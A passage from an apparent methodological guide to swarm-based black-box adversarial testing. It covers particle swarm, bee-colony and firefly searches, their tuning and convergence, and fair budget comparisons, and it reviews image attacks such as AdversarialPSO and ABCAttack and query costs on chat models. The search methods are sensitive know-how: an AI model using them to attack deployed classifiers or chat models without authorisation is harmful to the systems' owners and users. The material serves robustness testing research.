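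On a chat model where each score takes 16 replies, the same budget allows only 625 scores. A particle swarm could run for 14 rounds, while a firefly program that scores every move would run out before finishing one. Two papers can therefore both report a firefly search with 40 candidates and 100 rounds but differ almost twentyfold in the number of scores used, depending on whether the program scores every move.

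### Where the three behave differently

Particle swarm and firefly searches use scores only to decide which of two positions is better. Replacing the score 1 − p with −log p, where p is the probability of "dog", keeps the candidates in the same order and so changes none of the moves. The bee colony's onlookers also respond to the size of the score. If two sources have "dog" at 0.5 and 0.1, the second attracts 64% of the onlookers with 1 − p and 77% with −log p. A score with a size penalty can also fall below zero, in which case the lottery formula doesn't give valid probabilities unless the tester first converts the scores to positive numbers.

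Bee-colony search changes one coordinate at a time, which is a disadvantage when alterations work only in combination. For example, a little more rotation or a little more darkening might each lower the score, while both together raise it. The bee-colony trial at (0.3, 0.4) changes only the rotation, so it scores worse and the search rejects it. Firefly and particle swarm steps change both coordinates at once, so they can reach the better region directly. When the coordinates affect the score separately, changing one at a time works better because it preserves good values in the others.

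The bee colony's single-coordinate steps can cope with dependent coordinates if the search has enough evaluations. Karaboga and Basturk tested the bee colony on Rosenbrock's function, a standard test problem in which the coordinates depend strongly on each other. With 50 coordinates and 500,000 evaluations, the average final value over 30 runs was 0.13, where 0 is perfect. Differential evolution finished at 35 and particle swarm at 5,142, though the figures for these other algorithms came from an earlier paper. Few testers could send half a million queries for one search.

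The three algorithms also differ in how they retain good positions. A particle may move to a worse position, but it remembers its own best, which keeps pulling it back. The bee colony keeps a source until it finds a better one or the source reaches the limit. A candidate in Yang's original firefly algorithm has no memory, so it can leave a good position and lose it. These differences don't affect a tester who logs every failure input when it is queried, which is sensible with any of the three.

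When the score is flat, all three methods waste queries. Firefly candidates have no better one to follow, so they take random steps. A particle swarm program has to break the tie between neighbours, usually by taking the first on the list, and each particle then searches between its own starting point and an arbitrary other one. No bee-colony trial improves the score. With 40 sources, at most one query in 81 then goes to a new random position, and the rest change one coordinate of a stored source.

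### The case against animal metaphors

Bee-colony and firefly searches are two of many nature-inspired algorithms. In *Comprehensive Taxonomies of Nature- and Bio-inspired Optimization*, Molina, Poyatos and colleagues (2020) reviewed more than 300 such algorithms and classified them in two ways, by their source of inspiration and by how they generate new candidates. They found little connection between the two classifications and concluded that more than a third of the algorithms were versions of classical ones. Lones attributes part of the confusion to papers that describe their methods in the language of wolves or bats, so that even specialists need considerable time to see that two methods do the same thing.

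Camacho-Villalón and colleagues examined six of the most cited examples: the grey wolf, moth-flame, whale, firefly, bat and antlion algorithms. They rewrote each one in plain terms, split it into components and looked for the same components in older work. They concluded that the animal had not contributed an idea that was both useful and new in any of the six. They classed five of the algorithms, including the firefly, as variants of particle swarm optimisation, and the antlion as a variant of evolution strategies, a family of methods from the 1970s that keep the best of many random variations.

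Their derivation for the firefly algorithm starts from a particle swarm without velocity, which Peña published in 2008. Its rule is

x′ = x + ε(y − x)

where ε is now a single number and y combines the positions of one or more other particles. If y is the better candidate and ε is 0.59, this is exactly the noiseless firefly step to (0.36, 0.64). The exponential in the pull has a precedent in a particle swarm from 2007 that sets the strength of attraction with an exponential function. Attraction to many candidates at once comes from the "fully informed" particle swarm of 2004,

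v′ = χ(v + Σφaₖ⊙(pₖ − x))

where the sum runs over all neighbours k, pₖ is a neighbour's own best, φ sets the strength, aₖ is a random vector and χ = 0.7298 keeps the velocity in check. The firefly algorithm counts only the candidates that score higher.

The firefly algorithm uses brightness, which is another word for the score, and the fading of light with distance. It does not model the insects' rhythmic flashing.

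Camacho-Villalón and colleagues match the components convincingly, but their conclusion goes slightly further than their derivation supports. They say that the ideas in all six algorithms had been around for years, but Yang and He date the firefly algorithm to late 2007 and early 2008, which makes it about as old as Peña's rule. More importantly, the 2007 particle swarm bases its exponential on the difference in score between a particle and the best one, while the firefly algorithm uses distance. Camacho-Villalón and colleagues call this difference minor, but Yang's defence depends on it.

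Three of the critics, Camacho-Villalón, Dorigo and Stützle, also helped write a public letter, *Metaphor-based metaheuristics, a call for action*, which appeared online in November 2021. In it, Aranha, Camacho Villalón and colleagues (2022) ask journals to reject new metaphor-based algorithms unless the paper describes the method in standard terms, shows that the method adds something new and useful, gives a scientific reason for the metaphor and compares the method fairly with the best existing ones. More than 90 researchers signed the letter. Three journals, including *Swarm Intelligence*, had already adopted policies of this kind.

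The critics accept nature as a source of ideas. Dorigo, who is one of them, introduced ant colony optimisation in the early 1990s, and Camacho-Villalón and colleagues count it and particle swarm optimisation among the successes. For a tester, Aranha and colleagues' complaint about evidence matters more than their complaint about vocabulary. They write in their letter that papers often compare a new algorithm with old or weak versions of competing algorithms, so a published win is a poor reason to choose the new one.

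### Does a firefly swarm split into groups?

Yang and He defended the firefly algorithm (FA) in 2018, under the heading "FA is not PSO". Their main argument is that near candidates attract each other more strongly than distant ones, so the swarm splits into groups on its own, and each group can settle on a different local optimum. If the candidates far outnumber the optima, they say, the swarm can find all the optima at once. This would help a tester who wants several different failures from one search.

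The two points from the example can be used to check whether the swarm forms separate groups. Suppose each point is the top of a peak in the score, and the peak at (0.6, 0.8) is higher. Twenty candidates are on the higher peak, and x is the best candidate on the lower one. If the swarm forms separate groups, x should stay where it is. Under Yang's original rule, x moves towards each of the twenty in turn. Without noise and with β₀ = 1, the outcome depends on γ.

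| γ | Share of the gap closed by the first move | What happens to x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | It reaches the higher peak within one round |
| 10 | 0.55% | It covers 27% of the gap in the first round and the rest in the second |
| 25 | 0.0002% | It covers less than 0.5% of the gap in 100 rounds |

The groups stay apart at γ = 25, so the mechanism can work, but it fails easily. At γ = 10, the lower peak loses its best candidate, x, within two rounds. Each pull on x is very weak, but twenty of them add up, and each grows stronger as the gap closes. No candidate on x's own peak scores higher than x, so none of them pulls it back.

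Choosing γ is therefore the hard part. Yang and He suggest 1/L², where L is the typical size of the search space, or a starting value of 1 if the tester knows nothing about the scale. In this example both suggestions give γ = 1, and the two groups merge in the first round. A value of 25 corresponds to a range of 1/√25 = 0.2, less than a third of the distance between the peaks. To pick it, the tester has to know roughly how far apart the peaks are, which is seldom known before the search. If γ is too high, the candidates no longer influence one another and each wanders alone. A workable value is even harder to find for an image with thousands of coordinates.

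Noise can also break up a group, because in Yang's rule each of the twenty moves adds its own noise. With α = 0.2, the value from one of Yang's demonstrations, twenty moves would scatter a candidate by about 0.26 in each coordinate, more than the 0.2 range that held the groups together, though Yang and He recommend reducing α as the search goes on.

Their stricter version of the algorithm does better in this test. It scores x only after x has made all its moves for the round, and returns x to its previous position if the score has dropped. At γ = 10, x ends its first round 27% of the way across. If that spot lies in the valley between the peaks, the program rejects the move and x stays on its own peak. But here the groups survive because of the acceptance rule, which differential evolution and the bee colony also have. At γ = 1 the rule doesn't help, because x lands on the higher peak and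 the program accepts the move.

The published experiments offer only limited evidence that the firefly algorithm can find several optima. Yang compared it with a genetic algorithm and a particle swarm on ten test functions, and the firefly algorithm needed the fewest evaluations on all ten. However, Yang recorded only how often and how quickly each method reached the global optimum. On a function with 18 minima, the firefly algorithm succeeded in 100% of runs with about 12,600 evaluations on average, against 92% and about 24,000 for the particle swarm, but Yang doesn't report how many of the minima either method found. Fister and colleagues mention an earlier test in which the firefly algorithm found several optima of a function with two coordinates and four peaks, which supports the claim for small, simple spaces.

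Yang's particle swarm was also a weak baseline. It had no inertia weight, so each particle kept its full previous velocity, although the same paper calls inertia probably the most noticeable improvement to the method. With full velocity and both coefficients at 2, as in Yang's runs, the particle in the worked example would have moved to (0.9, 0.8) instead of (0.67, 0.70), overshooting the better point by half in the first coordinate.

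Yang and He also argue that particle swarms can gather too early around a bad global best, and that the firefly algorithm avoids this because its formula has no term for the global best. But the best candidate in a firefly swarm still attracts all the others, and does so strongly at γ = 1. They also say that the algorithm includes differential evolution, simulated annealing and a form of particle swarm as special cases, so it's no surprise that it can outperform them. But a method that reduces to another at a particular setting only matches it at that setting. The tester still has to find a setting that does better, and that search uses queries.

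Glowworm swarm optimisation, which Krishnanand and Ghose published in 2005, is an older algorithm that also limits attraction by distance. As Lones describes it, a candidate moves only towards others within a certain radius, which shrinks when many candidates are close by. Candidates beyond that radius exert no pull, however many there are. A tester who wants a swarm to find several failures at once could start with this algorithm or run a few small swarms separately.

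### What the bee colony is made of

Camacho-Villalón and colleagues' verdict doesn't cover the artificial bee colony, which was not among the six algorithms they analyzed, but its parts are easy to match with older ones. Differential evolution, which dates from the 1990s, also builds new candidates from the differences between existing ones, so its step length adjusts automatically in the same way. Karaboga and Basturk themselves describe how each new candidate in differential evolution competes with its parent and the better one survives. The bee colony uses the same rule, as did Su and colleagues in their one-pixel attack.

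Differential evolution gives every candidate the same chance of becoming a parent, whereas the onlookers give more trials to high scorers. They choose candidates with probability proportional to score, a method that Karaboga and Basturk call roulette wheel selection and that Camacho-Villalón and colleagues trace back to Holland's genetic algorithms of 1975. The "limit" rule adds random restarts for candidates that have stopped improving. *Artificial Bee Colony (ABC) Algorithm*, the web page of Karaboğa's research group at Erciyes University, describes the method as a combination of local and global search.

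The bee colony runs many hill climbs at once, gives the promising ones more queries and restarts the ones that are stuck. It is a borderline case by the standard that excludes differential evolution from swarm search, because its candidates share less information than particles or fireflies do. A candidate's step length and its share of the next queries depend on the other candidates, but no candidate follows another to a better region.

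The parts may still work well together. In *ABC-X*, Aydin, Yavuz and Stützle (2017) collected components from many published bee-colony variants into one adjustable program and used automatic configuration tools to choose the combination. The resulting versions beat the known ones, even after the same tools had tuned the known ones' numerical settings. Stützle is also one of the critics of metaphor-based algorithms, and this work follows their recommendation to improve the components and pay little attention to the name.

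A tester can do the same on a smaller scale by switching off one part at a time. Replacing the partner's step length with a random one tests whether the sources benefit from each other's positions. Giving every source the same number of trials tests whether the onlookers help. If the attack success rate stays the same after both changes, the tester can simply run hill climbing with restarts, which is all that remains of the algorithm. Liu and colleagues' bee-colony search on chat models already omits the partner.

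## Setting the parameters and noticing premature convergence

Each of the three algorithms has some settings that keep candidates spread out and others that draw them together. Too much spread makes the search resemble random search, while drawing candidates together too strongly leads to premature convergence. The table lists common starting values and what tends to happen at the extremes.

| Setting | Common value | Too low | Too high |
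|---|---|---|---|
| Particle swarm: inertia weight w | About 0.7 | Particles slow down early | Particles overshoot by more and more |
| Particle swarm: coefficients c₁ and c₂ | About 1.5 each | Particles drift past good positions | Particles overshoot by more and more |
| Bee colony: limit | Coordinates × sources | The search drops sources it could still improve | Stuck sources go on using queries |
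| Firefly: fading rate γ | 1 (range 0.1 to 10) | Every candidate attracts all the worse ones, and the swarm gathers | Candidates wander at random |
| Firefly: noise α | 0.2 | The swarm cannot leave a local optimum | Noise drowns out the attraction |

In a particle swarm, if c₂ is 0, the particles share no information and the swarm is a set of separate searches. If c₁ is 0, each particle heads only for its neighbours' best position, so the swarm converges quickly. In a bee colony, the onlookers concentrate the search and the limit spreads it out.

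The firefly values come from Yang's *Firefly Algorithm, Stochastic Test Functions and Design Optimisation* (2010). Yang found that 15 to 50 candidates were enough for most problems. Fister and colleagues give the usual range for γ. The bee colony's limit follows the advice of the algorithm's inventor, which Ampellio and Vassio also adopted. They tried six colony sizes from 4 to 128 on problems where each evaluation takes a lot of computation, and the standard algorithm did best with a colony of 8.

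The best limit varies with the problem. *Improved Binary Artificial Bee Colony Algorithm* (2020) tried limits from half to four times the product of the population size and the number of coordinates. With 20 candidates and a limit of twice that product, the search found the optimum in 24 of 30 runs on one test problem and 13 of 30 on another. Lower limits tended to leave the search stuck in a local optimum.

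Researchers often regard inertia as the most influential particle swarm setting, according to *Cosmological Parameter Estimation using Particle Swarm Optimization* (2025). One common schedule starts with high inertia, for a wide search, and lowers it steadily. *Particle Swarm Optimization for Quantum Circuit Synthesis* (2025) got better scores with an inertia weight that fell to 0.3 than with a constant one. With such a schedule, the tester has to fix the number of rounds in advance, because a search that stops early never reaches its low-inertia phase.

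### When a particle swarm is stable

A particle that overshoots its target by more each time will swing ever more widely. Cleghorn and Stapelberg (2020), in *Particle Swarm Optimization*, call a swarm stable if the mean and variance of each particle's position both settle to constant values. When c₁ and c₂ are equal, the condition is

−1 < w < 1 and 0 < c₁ + c₂ < 24(1 − w²)/(7 − 5w)

With w at 0.7, the coefficients must add up to less than 3.50. A value of 1.5 each is therefore stable, and 2 each is not. For unequal coefficients, Cleghorn and Stapelberg replace the upper bound with

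c₁ + c₂ < 4(1 − w²) / [1 − w + (1 + w)(c₁² + c₂²) / (3(c₁ + c₂)²)]

If c₁ is 0 and w is still 0.7, this bound falls to 2.35. A tester who moves all the pull to the neighbours' best, by setting c₁ to 0 and c₂ to 3, therefore makes the swarm unstable even though c₁ + c₂ is still 3.

At an inertia of w = 1, the bound is zero, so no positive coefficients are stable. Yang's 2009 comparison of the firefly algorithm with particle swarm used this inertia. Unless the program limited the velocities in some other way, the particle swarm was unstable, which is another reason to distrust that comparison.

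Inside the stable region, the exact parameter values can have fairly little effect on performance. *Enhancing Discrete Particle Swarm Optimization for Hypergraph-Modeled Influence Maximization* (2026) tested a swarm that picks the most influential members of a network. It varied w from 0.1 to 0.9 with both coefficients at 0.5, then varied the coefficients from 1 to 2 with w at 0.5. Results changed little, and w = 0.7 did best. By the formula for ordinary particle swarms, all these settings are stable except c₁ = c₂ = 2, which lies exactly on the bound. The results are therefore not evidence that the exact values matter as little outside the stable region.

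A stable particle doesn't have to stand still. Andriciuc, Popescu and Turturean (2026), in *Non-Gaussianity of the Stagnation Law in Particle Swarm Optimization*, analysed one coordinate of a particle whose own best position P and neighbours' best position G have stopped changing. If both coefficients equal c, their equations give the standard deviation of the positions it goes on visiting as

(|G − P|/2) · √[c(1 + w) / (12(1 − w²) − c(7 − 5w))]

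The table shows the result for c = 1.5.

| Inertia weight w | Standard deviation, as a multiple of the gap between P and G |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.86 |
| 0.75 | 1.3 |
| 0.78 | 3.7 |
| 0.8 | None, because the swarm is unstable |

Raising w from 0.7 to 0.78 makes the particle search more than four times as widely, so small changes in w have a large effect near the bound. The formula also shows that the spread is proportional to the gap between the two best positions, so if they coincide, the spread shrinks to zero and the particle stops moving. Stable particles settle down, but not necessarily at a good position.

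### How a stable swarm stops in the wrong place

Suppose the swarm from the earlier example has found the best rotation for the dog photograph but could still raise the score by darkening it. The particles are moving by about 0.1 in rotation and only 0.001 in darkness. A typical step lowers the score by 0.05 through rotation and raises it by 0.0005 through darkness, so the new position scores worse and the stored bests don't change. With no new bests, movement shrinks by about the same factor in both coordinates. The loss from rotation therefore keeps outweighing the gain from darkness until the swarm stops, even though darkening the photograph alone would have raised the score.

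*Particles Prefer Walking Along the Axes* (Schmitt and Wanka, 2013) found that particle swarms tend to create this imbalance themselves. Schmitt and Wanka tracked each coordinate's potential, which is the sum of every particle's speed and its distance from the swarm's best position in that coordinate. In one experiment, ten particles climbed a slope that rose equally in ten coordinates. After 500 rounds, one coordinate had far more potential than the others, whose potentials were roughly equal.

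They attribute this to one coordinate gaining a lead by chance. The particle furthest ahead in that coordinate then keeps setting the swarm's best position, which pulls all the others in the same direction and speeds them up. In the other coordinates, the best position tends to lie in the middle of the swarm, so it pulls particles in opposite directions.

They also ran swarms on a simple bowl-shaped function whose only local optimum is the bottom. With 60 coordinates, 10 particles and 100,000 rounds, the average final value over 1,000 runs was 12.2, where 0 is perfect. The coordinate with the most potential ended within about two billionths of its correct value, on average. The coordinate with the least potential was still 1.3 away and had practically stopped moving. With 150 coordinates and 20 particles, the average final value was 12.0.

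*Explanation of Stagnation at Points that are not Local Optima* (Rass, Schmitt and Wanka, 2015) studied the same failure with the standard settings w = 0.73 and c₁ = c₂ = 1.50. On the bowl, three particles eventually optimised seven coordinates and left the rest stuck, however many there were. Two particles optimised only three. The paper proves that such swarms almost surely stop at a point that is not a local optimum. The proof relies on assumptions about how movement shrinks, which the experiments supported.

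The same imbalance could arise in image searches, because an image has far more coordinates than a swarm has particles. The size of the effect is uncertain, because 40 particles can complete only 249 rounds with 10,000 queries, far fewer than in these experiments. A limit of ±0.1 on each colour value also stops any coordinate from moving very far, and Rass and colleagues did not include such limits in their analysis.

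### Two searches with 3,072 coordinates

A change to a 32 by 32 colour photograph has 3,072 coordinates. Suppose each can lie anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1. The average squared difference between two random changes is then 0.2²/6, or 0.00667, per coordinate and 20.48 over the whole image.

In a firefly search with β₀ = 1, the strength of attraction at this distance is exp(−20.48γ).

| γ | Strength of attraction |
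|---|---|
| 0.008 | 0.85 |
| 0.049 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 |
| 1 | About 10⁻⁹ |
| 10 | About 10⁻⁸⁹ |

When γ has its usual value of 1, candidates have no noticeable effect on one another and the swarm moves at random. Setting γ to 1/20.48, or about 0.049, raises the attraction to 0.37. The earlier suggestion of 1/L² gives this value only if L is the typical distance between candidates, about 4.5. A tester who took L to be the width of one coordinate's range, 0.2, would set γ to 25 and remove the attraction entirely.

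Even the right γ doesn't create the separate groups that Yang and He describe. With so many coordinates, nearly all pairs of random candidates are about equally far apart, with squared distances mostly between 19.6 and 21.4. At γ = 0.049, their attractions mostly lie between about 0.35 and 0.38, so no candidate starts with a close neighbour. Groups would have to form later, when better candidates are already attracting all the worse ones. One move also brings two candidates close enough to raise their attraction from 0.37 to 0.67, so the swarm can switch from exploring to converging very quickly.

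The noise needs rescaling too. With α at 0.2, the noise in each firefly move can shift every coordinate by as much as 0.1 in either direction, the largest change the search allows. Yang advises multiplying α by the scale of each coordinate, which is 0.2 here. This reduces the maximum shift from noise to 0.02.

A bee-colony search has a different problem, which is that its sources move too little. If 25 sources share 10,000 queries, each gets about 400 trials, and each trial changes one coordinate. Some trials repeat a coordinate, so a typical source tries changes to about 375 coordinates, or 12% of them. Even if the search accepted every trial, the source would move only about 0.9 from its starting position, while the sources start about 4.5 apart. Most of each final image would still be its random starting pattern.

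Using fewer sources would help somewhat. With four, each gets about 2,500 trials and covers about 56% of the coordinates, while a single hill climber with all 10,000 trials would cover 96%. The recommended limit becomes 3,072 × 25, or 76,800 failed trials at one source. The colony would never reach that limit, so the restart rule would never trigger.

### Signs of premature convergence

A tester can watch for premature convergence without extra queries, because the search already has every candidate's position and score. The mean distance between candidates shows whether they are clustering, and it is easiest to read as a share of its starting value. For text or categories, the number of distinct candidates is often clearer. For example, a population of 40 with only three different sentences has little variety left. The best score so far shows whether the search is still making progress.

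| Distance between candidates | Best score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falling | Rising | Normal progress |
| Near zero | Flat | Convergence, possibly premature |
| Still large | Flat | A flat score, or too little attraction |
| Growing, with many candidates at the limits | Flat | Unstable settings |

The mean distance can mislead when the population has split. If 40 candidates form two tight groups of 20 that are as far apart as random candidates, the mean is still about half its starting value, although the search covers only two places. The tester can detect this by measuring the distance from each candidate to its nearest neighbour. In a particle swarm, the tester should also measure the distances between the stored bests, since these determine how widely the particles keep searching. Recording the potential of each coordinate can reveal the imbalance that Schmitt and Wanka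 describe.

A swarm also gathers around the best possible input, so gathering alone doesn't prove that convergence was premature. To check, the tester can use about 20 extra queries to try small changes to the best candidate, each to one randomly chosen coordinate in a random direction. If the score is smooth, roughly half of these changes will raise it unless the candidate is close to an optimum or a limit. Several improvements would show that the swarm stopped before reaching even a local optimum. The tester could then run a hill climb from that point, which takes few queries.

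Running the search again with different random seeds shows how much the result depends on luck. If the final scores vary widely, some runs have stopped too early or have not had enough queries. In Schmitt and Wanka's bowl experiments, the standard deviations were usually larger than the averages, so you could have learned little about the method from a single run. Similar scores from every seed are more reassuring, but all the runs may have stopped in the same large region.

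### Remedies and their costs

**Restarts.** Restarting gives the search new positions but discards the information gathered so far. Suppose one run of 10,000 queries finds a failure 45% of the time. With 40 particles, the same budget allows four runs of 2,500 queries, each with 61 rounds after the starting positions. If a short run succeeds 20% of the time, at least one of the four succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. If it succeeds only 10% of the time, that probability falls to 34%, and the long run is better. The two options break even when a short run succeeds about 14% of the time.

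This calculation holds only if the runs are independent attempts on the same photograph. A 20% success rate across many photographs could mean that the search succeeds every time on a fifth of them and never on the rest. Four runs per photograph would then still succeed on only 20%. The tester should therefore measure how often repeated short runs succeed on each case set aside for tuning.

**Neighbourhoods.** Arranging the particles in a ring slows convergence because each particle shares its best result only with its two neighbours. With 40 particles, a discovery takes 20 rounds to reach the opposite side of the ring. That delay is acceptable in a search of 249 rounds, but if testing a chat model requires repeated replies to each input and leaves only 14 rounds, the search would end before a good discovery could get that far.

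**Niching.** Niching keeps separate groups of candidates so that one good region can't attract them all, but each group has fewer candidates and queries. With 10,000 queries in total, four groups of ten particles can each run for 249 rounds, though a group of ten may be too small to make progress in a large space. Methods that define groups by distance also need a radius, which is hard to choose when all candidates start equally far apart, as in the photograph example.

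**Random steps.** Schmitt and Wanka replaced ordinary moves with random ones whenever the potential became small. This gave every coordinate an equal chance of moving again, and the random steps took over only when the swarm was converging. The tester has to choose the threshold and the step size. Random steps in a poor region still use queries.

Borghi, Huang and Kim (2026), in *Long-time Stability and Convergence of Particle Swarm Optimization*, instead added a small amount of noise that never disappears. They studied a modified swarm that has no personal bests and replaces the swarm's best with a weighted average. They proved that the swarm's average position gets close to the best possible point if the settings meet certain conditions and the swarm is large enough. In their proof, the permitted noise strength shrinks with the square root of the number of coordinates, so the limit for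 an image with 3,072 coordinates is about 1/55 of the limit for a single coordinate. The result supports using permanent noise, but testers can't use it to predict how many queries a search will need.

The search could use 192 coordinates instead of 3,072 by choosing changes for an 8 by 8 grid of coloured blocks, each covering 4 by 4 pixels. The average squared distance falls to 1.28, so a firefly search with γ = 1 has an attraction of 0.28. Each of the 25 bee-colony sources can try every coordinate about twice. However, the search can no longer find failures that depend on finer detail, so a negative result applies only to blocky changes, and the tester should report it that way.

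### Swarms that tune themselves

A program can also choose the settings during the search. *AutoPSO* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses one particle swarm to tune another. Each candidate in the outer swarm is a list of ten settings, including the inertia weight, four coefficients and the positions that particles should follow. The program runs an inner swarm with those settings and scores them by the best result that swarm finds. The inner swarm has two groups that move by different rules, and the outer swarm chooses the size of each.

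Yu and colleagues compared AutoPSO with five other self-adapting methods on 12 functions of 20 coordinates. Each method ran 11 times per function, with 24.8 million evaluations per run. AutoPSO matched or beat the others on most functions, although a version of differential evolution controlled by reinforcement learning did clearly better on three. The other methods had trained on the same set of problems beforehand, while AutoPSO started without training.

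On a function with 2,000 coordinates and many local optima, AutoPSO finished with an average error of 149, against 24,800 for a standard particle swarm. Both ran for 300 seconds on the same graphics processor, but their numbers of evaluations were not matched. Comparing them by time is reasonable for a formula that a processor can evaluate thousands of times in parallel, but less informative for a tester who pays for each query.

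Yu and colleagues also compared AutoPSO with fixed swarms using the same number of evaluations and reported large wins, but some of the figures look wrong. On two functions, AutoPSO's mean error and standard deviation are the same to every printed digit with 10 and 20 coordinates. For one of these functions, the 20-coordinate error is about two billionths in this comparison but 16.2 in the comparison with the self-adapting methods. The two comparisons may have used different budgets, but that wouldn't explain the repeated digits, so the size of the advantage over fixed swarms is uncertain.

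Yu and colleagues' tests of individual parts suggest that variety helps up to a point. On one difficult function, the average error was 7.5 with an undivided swarm, 4.6 with two groups, 19 with three and 18 with four. The difference between two groups and an undivided swarm was not statistically significant. Yu and colleagues think that extra groups leave too few particles in each and make good settings harder to find. Holding the inertia weight and coefficients constant raised the error on the same function to 56 but improved the result on another.

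Good settings did not transfer reliably. Yu and colleagues took the settings AutoPSO had found for each of four functions and used them on a fifth. The average errors ranged from 19 to 60, compared with 36 for the standard swarm in their main comparison, so one of the four sets was much worse than no tuning. Swarms using settings found with 20 coordinates often stalled when the function had 200. Testers should therefore be wary of reusing settings tuned on small images or short texts for larger inputs.

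Self-tuning also takes many queries because the program has to run a search to judge each group of settings. If each trial search uses 1,000 queries, a limit of 10,000 allows only ten trials and leaves no queries for a longer search with the best group. Failures found during the trials still count, but ten trials are very few for choosing ten settings.

### Tuning competing methods fairly

Tuning one method while leaving its competitor at default settings can make them appear to differ in performance when they are almost equal. *Quantifying the Impact of Parameter Tuning on Nature-Inspired Algorithms* (Crossley, Nisbet and Amos, 2013) tested seven algorithms with default settings and again after tuning. The tuning used a racing method, which tries many settings side by side and drops those that fall clearly behind. The test functions were artificial and had up to ten coordinates. Each algorithm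 ran 100 times on each function, with 20,000 evaluations per run.

The table gives average errors for three of the algorithms on functions with different numbers of local optima.

| Algorithm | Default settings | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Particle swarm | 0.025 | 0.014 |
| Genetic algorithm | 0.093 | 0.015 |
| Hill climbing with random steps | 0.266 | 0.072 |

A tuned particle swarm looks more than six times as good as an untuned genetic algorithm, but the two are almost equal when both are tuned. The swarm's advantage over hill climbing similarly shrinks from a factor of 19 to a factor of 5. These functions are much simpler than an image classifier, so the exact ratios won't carry over, but tuning only one method can distort any comparison in the same way.

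Tuning can also make results worse on new cases. When Crossley and colleagues varied the number of coordinates, the genetic algorithm's average error rose from 0.420 to 0.529 after tuning. Another algorithm did slightly worse, and they suggest this was because its settings fitted the tuning functions too closely.

A tester should therefore choose settings on one set of photographs or prompts and measure success on another. Suppose 20 combinations of settings all have a true success rate of 50%, and the tester tries each on ten separate photographs. There is a 68% chance that at least one combination will succeed on eight or more. Reporting that score as the method's success rate would overstate it badly, while the score on a new set of photographs would average 50%.

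The reported number of queries should include those used for tuning. Trying 20 combinations of settings on ten photographs, with 10,000 queries each, takes 2 million queries. If the final test covers 100 photographs, tuning adds 20,000 queries per photograph, twice as many as the search itself, but if the tester reuses the settings on 10,000 photographs, it adds only 200 per photograph. The report should give the tuning and search totals separately, so that readers can work out how many queries they would need for their own use.

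Competing methods should get the same number of tuning queries, the same tuning cases and the same procedure for choosing settings. For hill climbing, this means tuning the step size and the number of failed steps before a restart. Random search may have nothing to tune except the distribution it draws from. In that case, it is useful to also run random search with the swarm's tuning queries added as extra draws, which shows whether tuning was a better use of those queries.

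## Comparing swarm search with simpler searches on equal budgets

A fair comparison gives every method the same search space, cases, query budget and tuning effort. It includes random search, greedy search and local search with restarts, because a swarm has to beat these to justify its extra settings. Methods that use random numbers need several runs with different seeds.

### What has to be equal

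The search space includes the size bound or the list of substitutes, as well as smaller rules such as whether a search may change the same word twice. The budget must cover every query, including queries that score the starting population, find out which words matter, and trim a change after it has succeeded.

Success rates mean little when searches have no budget limit. In *Evolution Attack On Neural Networks* (2019), Luo, Yang and colleagues let four evolutionary algorithms run until the classifier gave the intended wrong label. Every algorithm therefore succeeded on every image, and the researchers had to compare the algorithms mainly by how closely the altered images resembled the originals.

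Many papers average the number of queries over successful cases only, which makes a method look slower if it also solves hard cases. Suppose 50 photographs are easy and 50 are hard, and each search has a budget of 10,000 queries. Method A needs 100 queries for each easy photograph and fails on every hard one. Method B also needs 100 for each easy photograph, but it solves each hard one in 3,000. The averages over successes are 100 for A and 1,550 for B, so B looks about 15 times slower even though it does at least as well on every photograph. If each failed search counts as the full 10,000 queries, the averages become 5,050 for A and 1,550 for B. A curve of success rate against budget is even better, because readers can look up the result for their own budget.

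Testing both methods on the same cases also shows which failures only one of them finds. Suppose a swarm succeeds on 70 of 100 photographs, a greedy search succeeds on 65, and both succeed on 60. The swarm alone then succeeds on 10 and the greedy search alone on 5. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 30% of the time. A second greedy search with a new seed might also find several of the ten failures that only the swarm found. The tester should run the greedy search again, up to the same total number of queries, before concluding that only the swarm can find them.

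### Particle swarm and bee-colony attacks on images

*They Might Not Be Giants* (Mosli, Wright and colleagues, 2019) presented AdversarialPSO, an early particle swarm attack on image classifiers. Each of its ten particles starts as the original photograph with a random selection of colour values changed. The velocity determines only whether a colour value goes up or down, and a separate step size limits how far. After five rounds without improvement, the program doubles the step size and the size bound. Once the label flips, it removes as much of the change as it can.

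On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, AdversarialPSO succeeded in 99.6% of cases, using 1,224 queries on average. On 150 larger photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, it succeeded in 82.0% of cases, using 2,833 queries. The main comparison was with ZOO, an attack that estimates the gradient by slightly changing individual colour values, which succeeded on every CIFAR-10 photograph but used 128,000 queries.

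The saving is large, but the comparison is uneven because AdversarialPSO's changes were about seven times as large as ZOO's, by the usual measure of distance between images. AdversarialPSO's bound started at 0.05 and grew whenever the search was stuck, which gave it a larger search space on the hard cases. A competitor with a fixed bound of 0.05 would have had a harder task.

Mosli and colleagues also tried different swarm sizes on 100 CIFAR-10 photographs, this time with a fixed bound of 0.15 and no trimming.

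| Particles | Attack success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63% | 215 |
| 50 | 90% | 912 |
| 100 | 96% | 1,618 |

The swarm of 100 used about as many queries as seven or eight runs of the swarm of ten. It may have done better because its particles shared what they found, or because it had more random starting points. Running several small swarms independently, with the same total number of queries, would distinguish between these explanations.

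*ABCAttack* (Cao, Si and colleagues, 2022) is a bee-colony attack. The standard bee colony changes one coordinate per trial, but in *ABCAttack* each onlooker starts from the best candidate found so far and changes up to about half of the colour values at once. Some employed bees also start from the best candidate, and more do so as the search progresses. Because its candidates follow a leader, *ABCAttack* is closer to a particle swarm than the standard bee colony is.

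With a fixed bound of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries, ABCAttack succeeded on 98.6% of CIFAR-10 photographs, using an average of 330 queries per success. On 500 ImageNet photographs, it succeeded on 90.0%, with an average of 2,759 queries. Raising the limit from 30,000 to 50,000 queries increased the success rate only to 92.0%, so a larger budget did not help with most of the remaining photographs.

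Cao and colleagues compare ABCAttack's average of 330 queries with AdversarialPSO's 1,224, but AdversarialPSO also uses queries to trim its changes to the photograph, which ABCAttack doesn't do. Their tests also suggest that the random start matters. ABCAttack's average fell from 481 queries to 330, with almost the same success rate, when they let the starting candidates differ from the photograph by up to half of the bound instead of a tenth.

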